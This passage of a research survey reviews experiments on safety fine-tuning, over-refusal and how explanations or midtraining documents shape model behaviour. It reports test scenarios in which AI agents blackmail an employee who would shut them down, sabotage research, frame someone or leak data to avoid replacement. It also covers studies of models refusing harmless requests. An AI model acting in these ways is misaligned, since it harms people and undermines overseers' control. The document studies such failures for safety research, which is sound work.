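For the three smaller sizes, training on demonstrations alone worked better than training on pairs built from the model's own errors. Training on pairs built from a smaller model's errors worked better than either at every size. These results also conflict with those of Pan and colleagues, who saw little change in performance when they varied the quality of the rejected responses and kept the preferred ones fixed.

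Part of the benefit did not depend on where the boundary lay on a particular problem. When Cai and colleagues attached the smaller models' errors to the wrong problems, DPO still did better than with meaningless text of the same length. The 14B model scored 62.0% with mismatched errors, 60.9% with meaningless text, and 62.6% when errors and problems matched. Scrambling the order of the code also left some of the gain. The model seems to have learned partly to avoid the general features of weak code.

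The model's own errors were less useful because they were too likely. Cai and colleagues took eight wrong solutions per problem from one source and chose either less likely or more likely ones, matched for length and for the share of tests they passed. With errors from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the less likely ones gave 63.1% and the more likely ones 61.9%. The less likely errors did better for every source.

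Likelihood displacement would explain this, since a nearly correct program shares most of its code with the correct one, and making it less likely can make the correct one less likely too. The 14B model's results fit that account. After DPO on its own errors, the solution it built from the most probable token at each step was right slightly more often than after SFT alone (63.3% against 62.5%), while its sampled solutions were right less often. But when Cai and colleagues tracked changes in likelihood during training, those changes did not predict which source of errors would work best.

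The conflict with the safety results may come from differences between the tasks. A harmful answer and a refusal differ from the first sentence, so a model's own harmful samples are easy to tell from the preferred response, even though the model is likely to produce them. In code, the most likely errors are nearly correct answers. These mark the boundary of acceptable behaviour most precisely, but training against them is also most likely to make acceptable responses less probable.

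## Experiments on where models learn to refuse

Refusals are easy to recognise, so researchers can count violations and over-refusals in the same experiment. The same sentence, "I can't help with that", is acceptable after some prompts and unacceptable after others, so the model has to learn which prompts to refuse, and prompt contrast can teach this.

### Refusals alone

In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) fine-tuned each of five Arabic-capable chat models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, only on harmful prompts paired with refusals. The training data therefore had no harmless prompts for contrast. Their test set, AraSafe, contains 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts, none of which they used in training.

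Another language model, Qwen3Guard, classified each response as a refusal or not. It agreed with human reviewers on 88.7% of 300 responses, and its mistakes made the models look better. On a balanced part of that sample, its labels gave an over-refusal rate of 16.7% and a refusal rate of 82.0% on harmful prompts, compared with 23.3% and 76.7% from the reviewers' labels.

Each cell in the table gives the percentage of harmless prompts refused, then the percentage of harmful prompts refused.

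| Training steps | ALLaM-7B | Fanar-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 / 86 | 29 / 75 | 10 / 80 | 10 / 71 | 8 / 70 |
| 5 | 30 / 92 | 46 / 88 | 27 / 93 | 10 / 72 | 9 / 74 |
| 10 | 100 / 100 | 96 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 16 / 85 | 18 / 92 |
| 15 | 100 / 100 | 96 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 23 / 90 | 39 / 98 |
| 20 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 38 / 96 | 66 / 100 |
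| 30 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 83 / 100 | 85 / 100 |

Each step used 32 examples, so 320 correct demonstrations were enough to make three of the models refuse nearly everything. The two Qwen models passed 80% over-refusal after 960 demonstrations. All of these demonstrations fit the rule "refuse every request", and adding more refusals of harmful prompts could not rule it out.

The models did not learn that rule immediately. After ten steps, Qwen2.5-7B refused 92% of harmful prompts and only 18% of harmless ones. It could already distinguish many harmful prompts from harmless ones, and training on the first few hundred refusals used that ability before further training overrode it.

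### Helpful answers in the mixture

The usual remedy is to mix the refusals with helpful answers to ordinary requests. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) popularised this approach by showing that a small share of refusals made models much safer. Zbib and colleagues tried mixtures with 5% to 30% refusals. For each model, they chose the run with the least over-refusal among those that refused at least 90% of harmful prompts.

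| Model | Before training | 5% refusals | Largest share of refusals tested | Chosen run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 19.4 / 86.2 | 17.7 / 92.4 | 28.1 / 94.7 | 16.5 / 92.3 |
| Fanar-9B | 28.8 / 74.7 | 8.6 / 79.0 | 14.9 / 88.2 | 14.0 / 90.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.6 / 79.6 | 26.1 / 93.5 | 35.9 / 95.5 | 22.0 / 92.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5 / 71.1 | 22.6 / 92.0 | 35.3 / 96.3 | 22.6 / 92.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3 / 69.9 | 18.8 / 92.0 | 30.6 / 96.0 | 18.6 / 92.4 |

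The chosen run used 5% refusals for every model except Fanar, which needed 20% and still met the target in only two of three repeats. The mixtures also differed in the amount of training, so the table does not isolate the effect of the ratio. Refusing 95% of harmful prompts instead of 90% would have raised over-refusal by 8 to 23 points in four of the models, and no Fanar run reached 95%.

Training on helpful answers as well as refusals gave ALLaM and Fanar a better boundary. ALLaM refused 92.3% of harmful prompts both in its chosen run and at the fifth step of training on refusals alone, but over-refusal was 16.5% in the chosen run and 30.0% with refusals alone. Qwen2.5-7B's boundary improved almost not at all, since its tenth step on refusals alone (18.4% over-refusal, 92.0% of harmful prompts refused) was about as good as its chosen run. For that model, the helpful answers mainly kept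 a long training run from going past a point that it would otherwise have passed within minutes. Over-refusal in the Llama and Qwen models still more than doubled from its level before training.

The boundary also depended on how the prompts were written. The harmful training prompts were in standard Arabic, and Zbib and colleagues tested the chosen models on prompts in Arabizi, Arabic written in Latin letters. Training raised Qwen2.5-3B's refusal of harmful Arabizi prompts only from 22.9% to 34.8%. After training, Llama refused 88.6% of them but also 57.1% of the harmless ones, up from 49.6%. These figures are less reliable than the others because Qwen3Guard was right only 77.5% of the time on Arabizi.

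Not every response that fails to refuse a harmful prompt gives harmful help. In the human check, 25 of 44 such responses did, and the other 19 were partial refusals, confused text or safe redirections. The violation rate is therefore lower than the non-refusal rate.

### Harmless wording in harmful prompts

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, looked for what harmless prompts share with the harmful ones a model has learned to refuse. A typical training prompt asks how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. Without the harmful intent, it is a request for the steps to open a filing cabinet and retrieve documents. Xue and colleagues call this harmless part a refusal trigger, because the training example pairs its wording with a refusal too.

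They had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training prompts in this way and kept only the rewrites that GPT-4o would answer. Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 with its refusals removed declined 3.6% of the rewritten prompts. After training on refusals alone, it declined all of them. When refusals had a weight of 0.2 in the loss and ordinary helpful answers 0.8, it still declined 71.4%. Looser paraphrases, which dropped some of the objects and actions, lowered this to 45.4%.

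To fix this, Xue and colleagues paired the rewritten prompts with helpful answers and used these 248 examples in place of about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public data set. They left the refusals in the training data unchanged. The table gives percentages for the Llama model. A response counted as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot", and any other reply to a harmful prompt counted as a successful attack.

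| | Before training | Refusals and Alpaca | Refusals and 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused everyday questions (Koala) | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| Refused school maths (GSM8K) | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Refused harmless prompts in JailbreakBench | 10.0 | 96.0 | 56.0 |
| Refused hard look-alikes (OR-Bench) | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Did not refuse harmful prompts (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

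The matched examples reduced over-refusal on every test but also modestly reduced safety. Over-refusal remained above its starting level, although Xue and colleagues write that it fell below that level. More than half of the hard look-alikes still triggered refusals.

The Alpaca baseline is suspiciously weak. After training on 22,000 ordinary instructions, the model still declined 96% of school maths problems, so the refusals probably had far too much weight, and the size of the improvement may not carry over to a well-tuned mixture. A comparison within the new method is more convincing, and it shows that the benefit came from closely matching the wording of the harmful prompts. When Xue and colleagues built the harmless examples from looser paraphrases, refusals of everyday questions rose from 21.1% to 54.6%. With the loosest paraphrases they reached 60.3%, about the same as with Alpaca.

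The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning on the same Llama model. Using the matched examples instead of Alpaca reduced refusals of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts from 67% to 18%. Safety declined more than with SFT, as the share of SORRY-Bench prompts that the model did not refuse rose from 8.2% to 25.3%.

### Separating the prompts before teaching refusals

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traced the same problem to the model's internal representations. The researchers fine-tuned three base models on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals written by GPT-4o. During training, refusals of harmful prompts rose together with refusals of harmless prompts that resembled them. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing even a question about how hurricanes form reached about 10% partway through training, although the model never refused it.

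To explain this, they used the empirical neural tangent kernel, the factor in Ren and Sutherland's analysis that measures how much an update on one prompt carries over to another. They computed it for the first token of the response, where a refusal usually begins. The kernel value between harmful prompts and their look-alikes was high throughout fine-tuning, so each demonstrated refusal also made the model more likely to refuse the look-alikes. Ordinary SFT left this value roughly unchanged.

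Their method, discernment via contrastive refinement (DCR), adds a stage before safety training. This stage uses 250 harmless XSTest prompts that resemble harmful ones, along with 500 harmful prompts, to train a middle layer to represent prompts from the same group similarly and prompts from different groups differently. It gives the most weight to the pairs that are hardest to separate and keeps the later layers frozen. The stage contrasts only prompts and uses no harmful responses.

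Lu, Xu and colleagues prove that, under assumptions that include the frozen later layers, the carry-over between prompts x and x′ satisfies

‖K(x′, x)‖ ≤ c · h(x′)ᵀ Q h(x) + a small error,

where h is the representation at the trained layer, Q is a fixed weighting matrix and c is a constant. Making the two representations less similar therefore lowers the ceiling on the carry-over. A lower ceiling does not guarantee a lower value, but they also measured the carry-over on 25 prompts of each kind and found that it had fallen substantially.

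In the table, the first figure is the percentage of OR-Bench look-alikes the model answered, according to a filter for refusal phrases. The second is the percentage of its responses to 938 harmful prompts that a Llama safety classifier judged safe.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the mixture | 72 / 72 | 34 / 95 | 59 / 93 |
| SFT with the XSTest look-alikes added | 69 / 77 | 53 / 95 | 59 / 91 |
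| DCR, then SFT on the mixture | 83 / 81 | 71 / 94 | 85 / 91 |

Most of these models already answered the look-alikes from *The Art of Saying No* (2024), and DCR raised Qwen2.5-7B's answer rate from 87% to 96%. The researchers also report large gains on XSTest, but they had trained on those prompts. DCR used an extra training stage and 500 extra harmful prompts, so the comparison matched neither data nor compute. For the two larger models, an AI judge preferred DCR's responses to plain SFT's only about 46% of the time.

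The middle row seems to conflict with the results on refusal triggers. Adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, with helpful answers, did nothing for Llama here, while 248 such examples made a large difference in Xue and colleagues' experiments. The most likely reason is that the XSTest prompts were unrelated to the harmful prompts in the mixture, which came from another source. They taught the model that it can answer a question about killing a Python process, but the refusals covered other topics and wording. The XSTest prompts also made up only about 1% of the data. A harmless prompt of this kind seems to help most when the training set also contains the harmful prompt it resembles.

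### Adding DPO after the refusals

Zbib and colleagues followed their chosen SFT runs with DPO on 20,000 pairs. Half the pairs used harmful prompts, with a refusal preferred to a harmful answer. The other half used harmless prompts, and the researchers tested two versions of it. In the first version, one helpful answer was preferred to another. In the second, a helpful answer was preferred to a refusal, which directly labels over-refusal as an error. As before, each cell gives the percentages of harmless and harmful prompts refused.

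| Model | After SFT | DPO, two helpful answers | DPO, helpful answer over refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 16.5 / 92.3 | 17.3 / 88.0 | 16.3 / 88.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.6 / 92.8 | 17.8 / 85.7 | 17.9 / 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.6 / 92.4 | 14.7 / 90.3 | 13.8 / 89.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 22.0 / 92.8 | 28.3 / 94.5 | 31.3 / 96.2 |
| Fanar-9B | 14.0 / 90.0 | 30.1 / 97.2 | not measured |

DPO made the Qwen models refuse both harmful and harmless prompts less often, and made Llama and Fanar refuse both more often. ALLaM got worse, refusing fewer harmful prompts with about the same over-refusal. Both rates did not improve together in any of the nine measured cases. Llama's rates after DPO were also close to those of an SFT run that used no pairs, which had 10% refusals in its mixture and gave 31.2% and 95.3%.

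Labelling refusals of harmless prompts as errors had surprisingly little effect on over-refusal. Compared with the version that ranked two helpful answers, it changed over-refusal by about a point or less in three models and raised it by three points in Llama. The harmless prompts came from a general collection, and the models probably answered nearly all of them already. If so, the rejected refusals already had a low probability, and lowering it further did not affect the sensitive prompts on which the models over-refused.

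These were mostly single runs, and at least one was unstable. When the training file listed the harmful pairs first, Llama refused 74.8% of harmless prompts instead of 28.3%. The order probably didn't cause this, because the training software reshuffled the pairs. Differences of a few points between DPO runs therefore deserve little weight.

Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, found a clearer drawback. Responses in their data set, AIDSAFE, begin with written reasoning about safety policies. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on 9,000 such examples, about half of them for ordinary prompts, then ran DPO with 3,000 new prompts from a safety data set. The preferred response was the model's own. They produced the rejected one by adding a misleading belief to the prompt, which led the model to reason toward a worse answer. They used Google's ShieldGemma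 to judge safety and Claude 3 Sonnet to judge whether the model had refused.

| | Before training | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses, prompts like those in training | 76.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Safe responses, real users' unsafe prompts | 31.0% | 86.0% | 94.2% |
| Safe responses, jailbreak attempts | 51.1% | 94.0% | 94.9% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts answered | 98.8% | 91.84% | 80.67% |

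The gain was largest on prompts unlike the training data, so the bound did tighten. But over-refusal rose from about 8% to 19%. The SFT data had included ordinary requests, while the preference pairs came only from the safety data set, so the second stage lacked the contrast between ordinary and safety-related prompts that had limited refusals.

Results in Hausa appear to show the opposite. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on translated prompts from several categories of harm. People had corrected 3,000 of the translations, and another 7,000 were raw machine output. The SFT data contained no separate set of harmless requests. Gemini judged the responses to 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. Quality is a score from 0 to 1 for the language of the replies to harmful prompts.

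| Training | False refusals | Helpfulness on harmless prompts | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.096 | 0.256 | 0.021 |
| SFT, 3,000 examples | 0.405 | 0.180 | 0.238 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 0.245 | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| SFT then DPO, 3,000 examples | 0.110 | 0.255 | 0.023 |
| SFT then DPO, 10,000 examples | 0.110 | 0.235 | 0.036 |

Every version refused all the harmful prompts. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches a model to refuse fluently and DPO teaches it when to refuse.

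On every measure, the DPO models are close to the untuned model, and the paper's examples show the same similarity. Asked how to steal candles from a shop, both the untuned model and the DPO models produced garbled text about the shop without refusing. The judge counted this as a refusal because it contained nothing harmful. Asked about a Hausa dish, the untuned and DPO models replied in Chinese, while the SFT models replied in Hausa. Either DPO undid the SFT, or the DPO runs did not properly start from the SFT weights. In both cases, the low rate of false refusals comes from the untuned model and doesn't show that DPO found a better boundary.

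None of these three comparisons gave the SFT model an equal amount of further SFT on the preferred responses. The DPO models were always trained with SFT first, so they had more training and usually more prompts, and DPO's effect cannot be credited to the rejected responses. Cai and colleagues included that control in their experiments on code, where further SFT beat DPO on the model's own errors at three of four model sizes.

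### A model that starts by complying

All of the models in the Arabic study refused about 70% or more of harmful prompts before the researchers trained them further. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, worked with a Brazilian Portuguese model of 1.7 billion parameters that refused only 1% to 3%. They describe three attempts to correct this with DPO, the first two on an earlier generation of the model:

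- Pairs from an existing collection of harmful text did not help, and the model over-optimised.
- Pairs that preferred a good refusal to the model's own harmful answer gave nearly perfect training figures. The model still refused none of 16 new harmful prompts, and none of four that it had trained on.
- About 28,400 pairs from other researchers, together with a second preference data set, did not change the new model's safety either.

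The training log for the second attempt shows how this can happen. DPO's reward for a response is β times the change in its log-probability. With β = 0.1, the preferred refusals reached an average reward of 0.85, so their log-probability rose by 8.5 and each became about 4,900 times as probable. The harmful answers became about a sixth as probable. But a specific 40-token refusal starts with a tiny probability, and a 4,900-fold increase makes each token only about 24% more likely on average. If the model is much more likely to open with "Sure", that increase is too small to change the first word, and once the answer has begun with "Sure", the refusal's higher probability has no effect. The margin between the two rewards measured only changes in the probability of fixed responses, so it was a poor guide to what the model would write.

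SFT succeeded where DPO had failed. Menezes and colleagues fine-tuned the new model on 1,539 refusals, 280 helpful answers to sensitive but legitimate requests, and 1,700 general examples. It then refused 97.2% of 218 new harmful prompts and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. They read the six responses that their automatic check had not counted as refusals, and only one gave harmful help. Of four other Portuguese models they tested, the safest refused 70.6% of the harmful prompts and also refused 9.2% of the harmless ones.

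Reaching that result took three versions of the data. In the first, general examples made up only 10.6% of the mixture, and the model refused half of the harmless prompts. The researchers later varied this share while keeping the refusals and the sensitive requests fixed. Over-refusal fell from 32.4% when general examples made up 10% of the mixture to 8.8% at 40% and 5.9% at 50%, then rose to 11.8% at 60%. That rise is a difference of two prompts out of 34, so it may well be chance. The total number of training examples also grew with the share, from about 2,000 to about 4,500.

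The SFT and DPO runs used different data, and in two cases different models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. It does suggest that SFT works better than DPO when a model almost never refuses. SFT keeps raising the probability of the refusal's first token until the model produces it, while DPO's loss can become small before that happens.

### What the pairs contain and who wrote them

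Kumarage and colleagues also tried ordinary preference pairs, and their result shows how much the ranking method matters. They sampled several responses from their SFT model, scored them with ShieldGemma, and marked the one with the lowest risk of harm as preferred. The SFT model was already quite safe, so both responses in a typical pair followed the safety policies. After DPO on these pairs, the model always responded safely but answered as few as 51.82% of the harmless XSTest prompts.

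Razin and colleagues also trained on pairs in which both responses were acceptable, but likelihood displacement made their models refuse less. The way the pairs were ranked probably explains much of the difference. Their pairs often contained two refusals ranked by a general reward model, so neither response taught the model to be more cautious. A harm classifier, by contrast, will tend to rank the safe response that engages less with the request above the other. Across thousands of such pairs, the only thing the model can consistently learn is to be more careful, whether or not the prompt calls for it.

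Who writes the preferred refusals also matters. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways that Bilibili, a Chinese video company, built safety pairs for a chat model with 1.9 billion parameters. One used refusals written by people as the preferred responses, and the other used refusals the model itself produced when a system prompt told it to decline. Training on the human refusals inflated the refusal rate and made the model forget other abilities, while training on the model's own refusals did neither. The report gives no figures for this comparison.

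Its explanation is that the model assigned very low probability to the human refusals. Raising the probability of unfamiliar text requires large changes to the parameters, which also affect responses to other prompts. When the refusal is in the model's own words, training mostly has to change when the model uses it. But self-written refusals don't always prevent over-refusal. The preferred responses in AIDSAFE were the model's own, and over-refusal still rose because the pairs included no harmless prompts for the model to answer.

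### Where the model started

In the Arabic experiments, DPO on the same pairs moved over-refusal in opposite directions in two models that had refused at nearly the same rates after SFT. Llama-3-8B had refused 22.0% of harmless and 92.8% of harmful prompts, and Qwen2.5-3B had refused 22.6% and 92.8%. DPO raised Llama's over-refusal by nine points and lowered Qwen's by nearly five. The difference remains unexplained.

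Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, deliberately produced this kind of divergence. They made six copies of a partly pretrained model, OLMo-2-1B, and trained each on a further 500 million tokens of a different kind of text, about 1% of the amount used in its earlier training. All six then went through identical SFT on 100,000 instructions, some of which taught refusals, and identical DPO on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of general helpfulness preferences. Unlike the other studies, this one matched data and compute at every stage.

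Before SFT, one copy had last been trained on ordinary web text and the other on safety text. After SFT, the two were within about a point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability. DPO then removed many of the refusals learned in SFT. The table shows the fall in refusals of harmful prompts, in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

| Test | Web text last | Safety text last |
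|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| Unsafe prompts in XSTest | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The researchers detected refusals by their opening phrases, and this method matched a separate classifier on 97% to 99% of responses. They also removed test prompts that overlapped with the safety text.

The losses are large for training unrelated to safety. UltraFeedback rewards good answers to ordinary requests, and the model seems to have learned to answer more readily in general. This effect does not require rejected responses. When Lu, Tang and Cavallaro replaced DPO with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct greatest common divisors, the safety copy again lost far fewer refusals than the other copy. A boundary taught by SFT can therefore erode whenever later training leaves out the prompts that defined it.

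Safety text gave this protection only when it came last in pretraining. The text described harmful requests, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts. Another copy of the model, trained last on discussions of how AI models ought to behave, including published specifications, gained little or no protection. This is suggestive evidence for showing a model errors it might make along with their corrections. But the safety text also dealt with harmful requests far more directly, and the experiment did not test a version of it without the unsafe drafts.

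## Demonstrations that carry reasons and principles

The refusal studies mostly used demonstrations that showed what to do without explaining why. A demonstration can also give its reason, and the data are still positive-only. For the compound question, one might read: "Table salt, because its elements are chemically bonded. In salt water, the salt and the water are only mixed." A model that can apply this explanation has grounds for accepting carbon dioxide, which does not appear in the data, and for rejecting salt water. A demonstration without the explanation supports neither judgment, and a preference pair that ranks table salt over salt water supports only rejecting salt water.

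Several experiments in 2026 tested how much such explanations add, mostly by checking how models behave in situations unlike their training examples.

### Declining a temptation

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct a failure in its Claude 4 models. In fictional tests, the model works as an agent with a strong goal and comes across an unethical way to achieve it. In one test, it learns that the employee about to shut it down is having an affair, and could blackmail them. In the other two, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time, averaged over the three tests.

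The researchers first generated thousands of similar scenarios and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts, after a judge model had checked that the assistant declined the temptation in every one. They then repeated this with better responses, which they sampled by adding system prompt instructions such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception. They removed these instructions before training. The assistant also declined in the new responses, but it reasoned openly about the ethics of the situation in more of them.

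| Training data | Unethical option taken |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, ordinary responses that decline (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, responses with ethical reasoning (about 29 million tokens) | about 3% |
| The same, with more data (about 85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting | 19% |
| Advice to users (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

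The ordinary responses probably had so little effect partly because the model had generated them itself. It already declined most of the time, so it had little to learn from them.

The amount of data does not explain why the responses with ethical reasoning did better, since Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they cut the data sets to 8,000 transcripts each. But besides asking for reasons, the best instructions told the model to work openly within established rules and leave final decisions to humans. The responses may therefore have differed in what the assistant did as well as in how it explained itself, and the fall from 15% to 3% may reflect both.

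### Advice to someone else

The last two rows of the table come from a quite different data set, in which a user faces the dilemma and asks the assistant for advice. In one transcript, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to raise the limit on automated defences, which currently need human approval if they might affect more than 10% of the network. The assistant declines to pick a number, explains why the people responsible for the grid should make that decision, and suggests ways to speed up approval without giving up human control. The assistant has no tools in these conversations and nothing of its own at stake.

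Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. To produce the data, Claude first answered each user with instructions to follow its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how the model should think and behave. A fresh copy of Claude then rewrote the answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Nearly all the benefit came from this last step. Without it, the misalignment rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. Leaving out an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%, a change within the margin of error.

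Both versions of the data covered the same kinds of dilemma, so prompt coverage can't explain the improvement. The rewriting may have corrected poor advice as well as explaining good advice better, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

The advice data also improved behaviour more outside the three tests. On Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of failures, training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misaligned behaviour, even with 85 million tokens. The model trained on advice had the best overall score of those compared. Released models showed a similar gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. Those two models differed in many other ways, so the controlled comparison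 is better evidence.

A model can therefore have a low violation rate on tests that resemble its training data while its behaviour is only loosely bounded in other situations. The three tests also count only violations, so an agent that did nothing would pass them.

### Falling back on pretraining

Kutasov and colleagues think the original failure came from a gap in the data. Nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training consisted of chats without tools. They suggest that when an agent test fell outside that coverage, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way fiction about AI usually goes. Here the strict standard is "behave well" and the lax one is "behave well in chats". Good conduct in chats fits both, so the demonstrations leave the agent's conduct to whatever pretraining favours.

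In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the scenario called the AI Claude than when it used another name, which suggests its good conduct was tied partly to the Claude character. Another experiment added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to harmful chat requests used in reinforcement learning. The requests stayed the same and the tools were no use in answering them, but the model improved faster on the agent tests.

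They also argue that the failure did not come from training that accidentally rewarded misconduct, because alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning. But the run used only environments that target harmlessness, so it provides little evidence about whether training on coding or other capabilities contributed.

If models fall back on pretraining, changing what they learn there should help. The researchers trained a base model on generated documents in the style of pretraining text, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts that discuss Claude's constitution, and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories targeted blackmail or the other tests, and many concerned ordinary difficult conversations. After the same general chat training, a model trained on a large set of these documents used blackmail 19% of the time, compared with 65% for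 a model that wasn't. These rates cover only the blackmail test and come from training that started with a base model, so they can't be compared with the 22% above.

The stories were meant to show a character's reasons through narration, including how it handles criticism or sets boundaries. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced misalignment by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure whether the psychological detail mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked as well.

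### Reading the principles before the demonstrations

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) examines more closely how such documents affect later training on demonstrations. A model spec is a developer's description of intended behaviour, and midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The model first trains on generated documents that discuss the spec, then on demonstrations of the behaviour the spec describes.

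The simplest experiment used preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Such preferences could come from valuing either affordable things or American ones. The researchers gave documents explaining the preferences by affordability to one copy of Llama 3.1-8B, and documents explaining them by American culture to another. They then trained both copies on the same cheese conversations. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

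The demonstrations were equally consistent with both values, and the documents determined which one the model learned, even though no response was labelled as bad. Training on the documents alone, followed by general instruction training, had a weaker effect than training on both the documents and the cheese conversations.

Li and colleagues then ran agent tests in which a company's email assistant learns that it may be replaced and could prevent this by, for example, leaking data. In their spec, they explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why an AI with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the ends justify the means. The demonstrations were short conversations without tools. The table shows how often the models took harmful actions.

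| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The demonstrations in the middle row already include reasons, since each shows the model working through the spec's principles before answering. They were enough to produce most of the improvement in Qwen3 but not in Qwen2.5, where reading about the principles first made a very large difference.

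The documents' advantage depended on how many demonstrations followed. When Li and colleagues varied the number from 1,250 to 80,000, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to reach the same misalignment rate if it had first been trained on the documents. Qwen3 needed 60 times fewer when the demonstrations had no written reasoning, but only 10 times fewer when they did. With enough demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents, and both versions had misalignment rates near zero. These figures don't count the 41 million tokens of documents. On this test, the documents seem to have replaced a large number of demonstrations, but it is still unclear whether they provide something that demonstrations can't.

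A further experiment tested whether the reasons in a spec matter or only its level of detail. The researchers wrote three specs around the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third split them into many subrules and was as long as the second. Both longer specs led to less misalignment than the bare rules. The spec with explanations did better than the one with subrules on one specific failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

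A model can stretch a prohibition such as "do not expose the company to harm" to justify leaking data for the company's own good. Knowing the rule's purpose helps the model determine which applications are valid, as does a longer list of cases.

### Adding good examples or removing bad ones

Good documents could work simply by outweighing bad ones, since pretraining text contains many stories about hostile AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens, then midtraining them on 50 billion. They varied only the text about AI. Any generated documents they added made up about 1% of the total.

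The models then answered questions in which an AI can choose a good action or a tempting bad one. The researchers had based thousands of the added documents on each question drawn from articles, but no added document covered the questions drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action before any post-training.

| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions |
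|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |
| Most text about AI removed, good examples added | 4% | 4% |

Adding good examples did far more than removing text, and it worked on textbook questions too. But the filter removed most discussion of AI, including descriptions of good conduct, so the third row does not isolate the effect of removing bad examples. Tice and colleagues note that the filtered model had read hardly anything about AIs in high-stakes situations. Each question has two options, so a model that guesses picks the bad one half the time, and 45% is not far from that.

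In many of the good documents, the AI also considers the bad action and explains why it chose the good one. Two sets of fictional stories about virtuous AIs, which mostly lacked such high-stakes choices, did much worse. Tice and colleagues suggest two reasons: many of the tokens in stories go to plot and scenery, and the main documents resembled the test questions more closely. Either might explain why their stories failed where Anthropic's succeeded. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic combined its stories with discussion of the constitution.

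The advantage survived post-training. All the models went through the same SFT and DPO. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model given good examples then chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. Oddly, the model given extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, possibly because a model with a clear representation of bad conduct is easier to steer away from it later.

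These results all concern choosing between two written options, which is easier than acting well. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same good and bad documents on a model similar in size to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. Researchers trained one copy on 230,000 good documents, one on 230,000 bad ones and one on neither. They then gave each copy reasoning training in mathematics and coding, but no safety training.

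On the multiple-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though with smaller differences. On most tests of chat behaviour, the copy trained on good documents and the copy trained on bad ones scored similarly, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. The copy trained on bad documents did better on one test of concern for human well-being, and the copy trained on good documents did better on blackmail. Averaged over the agent tests, the three copies did not differ significantly.

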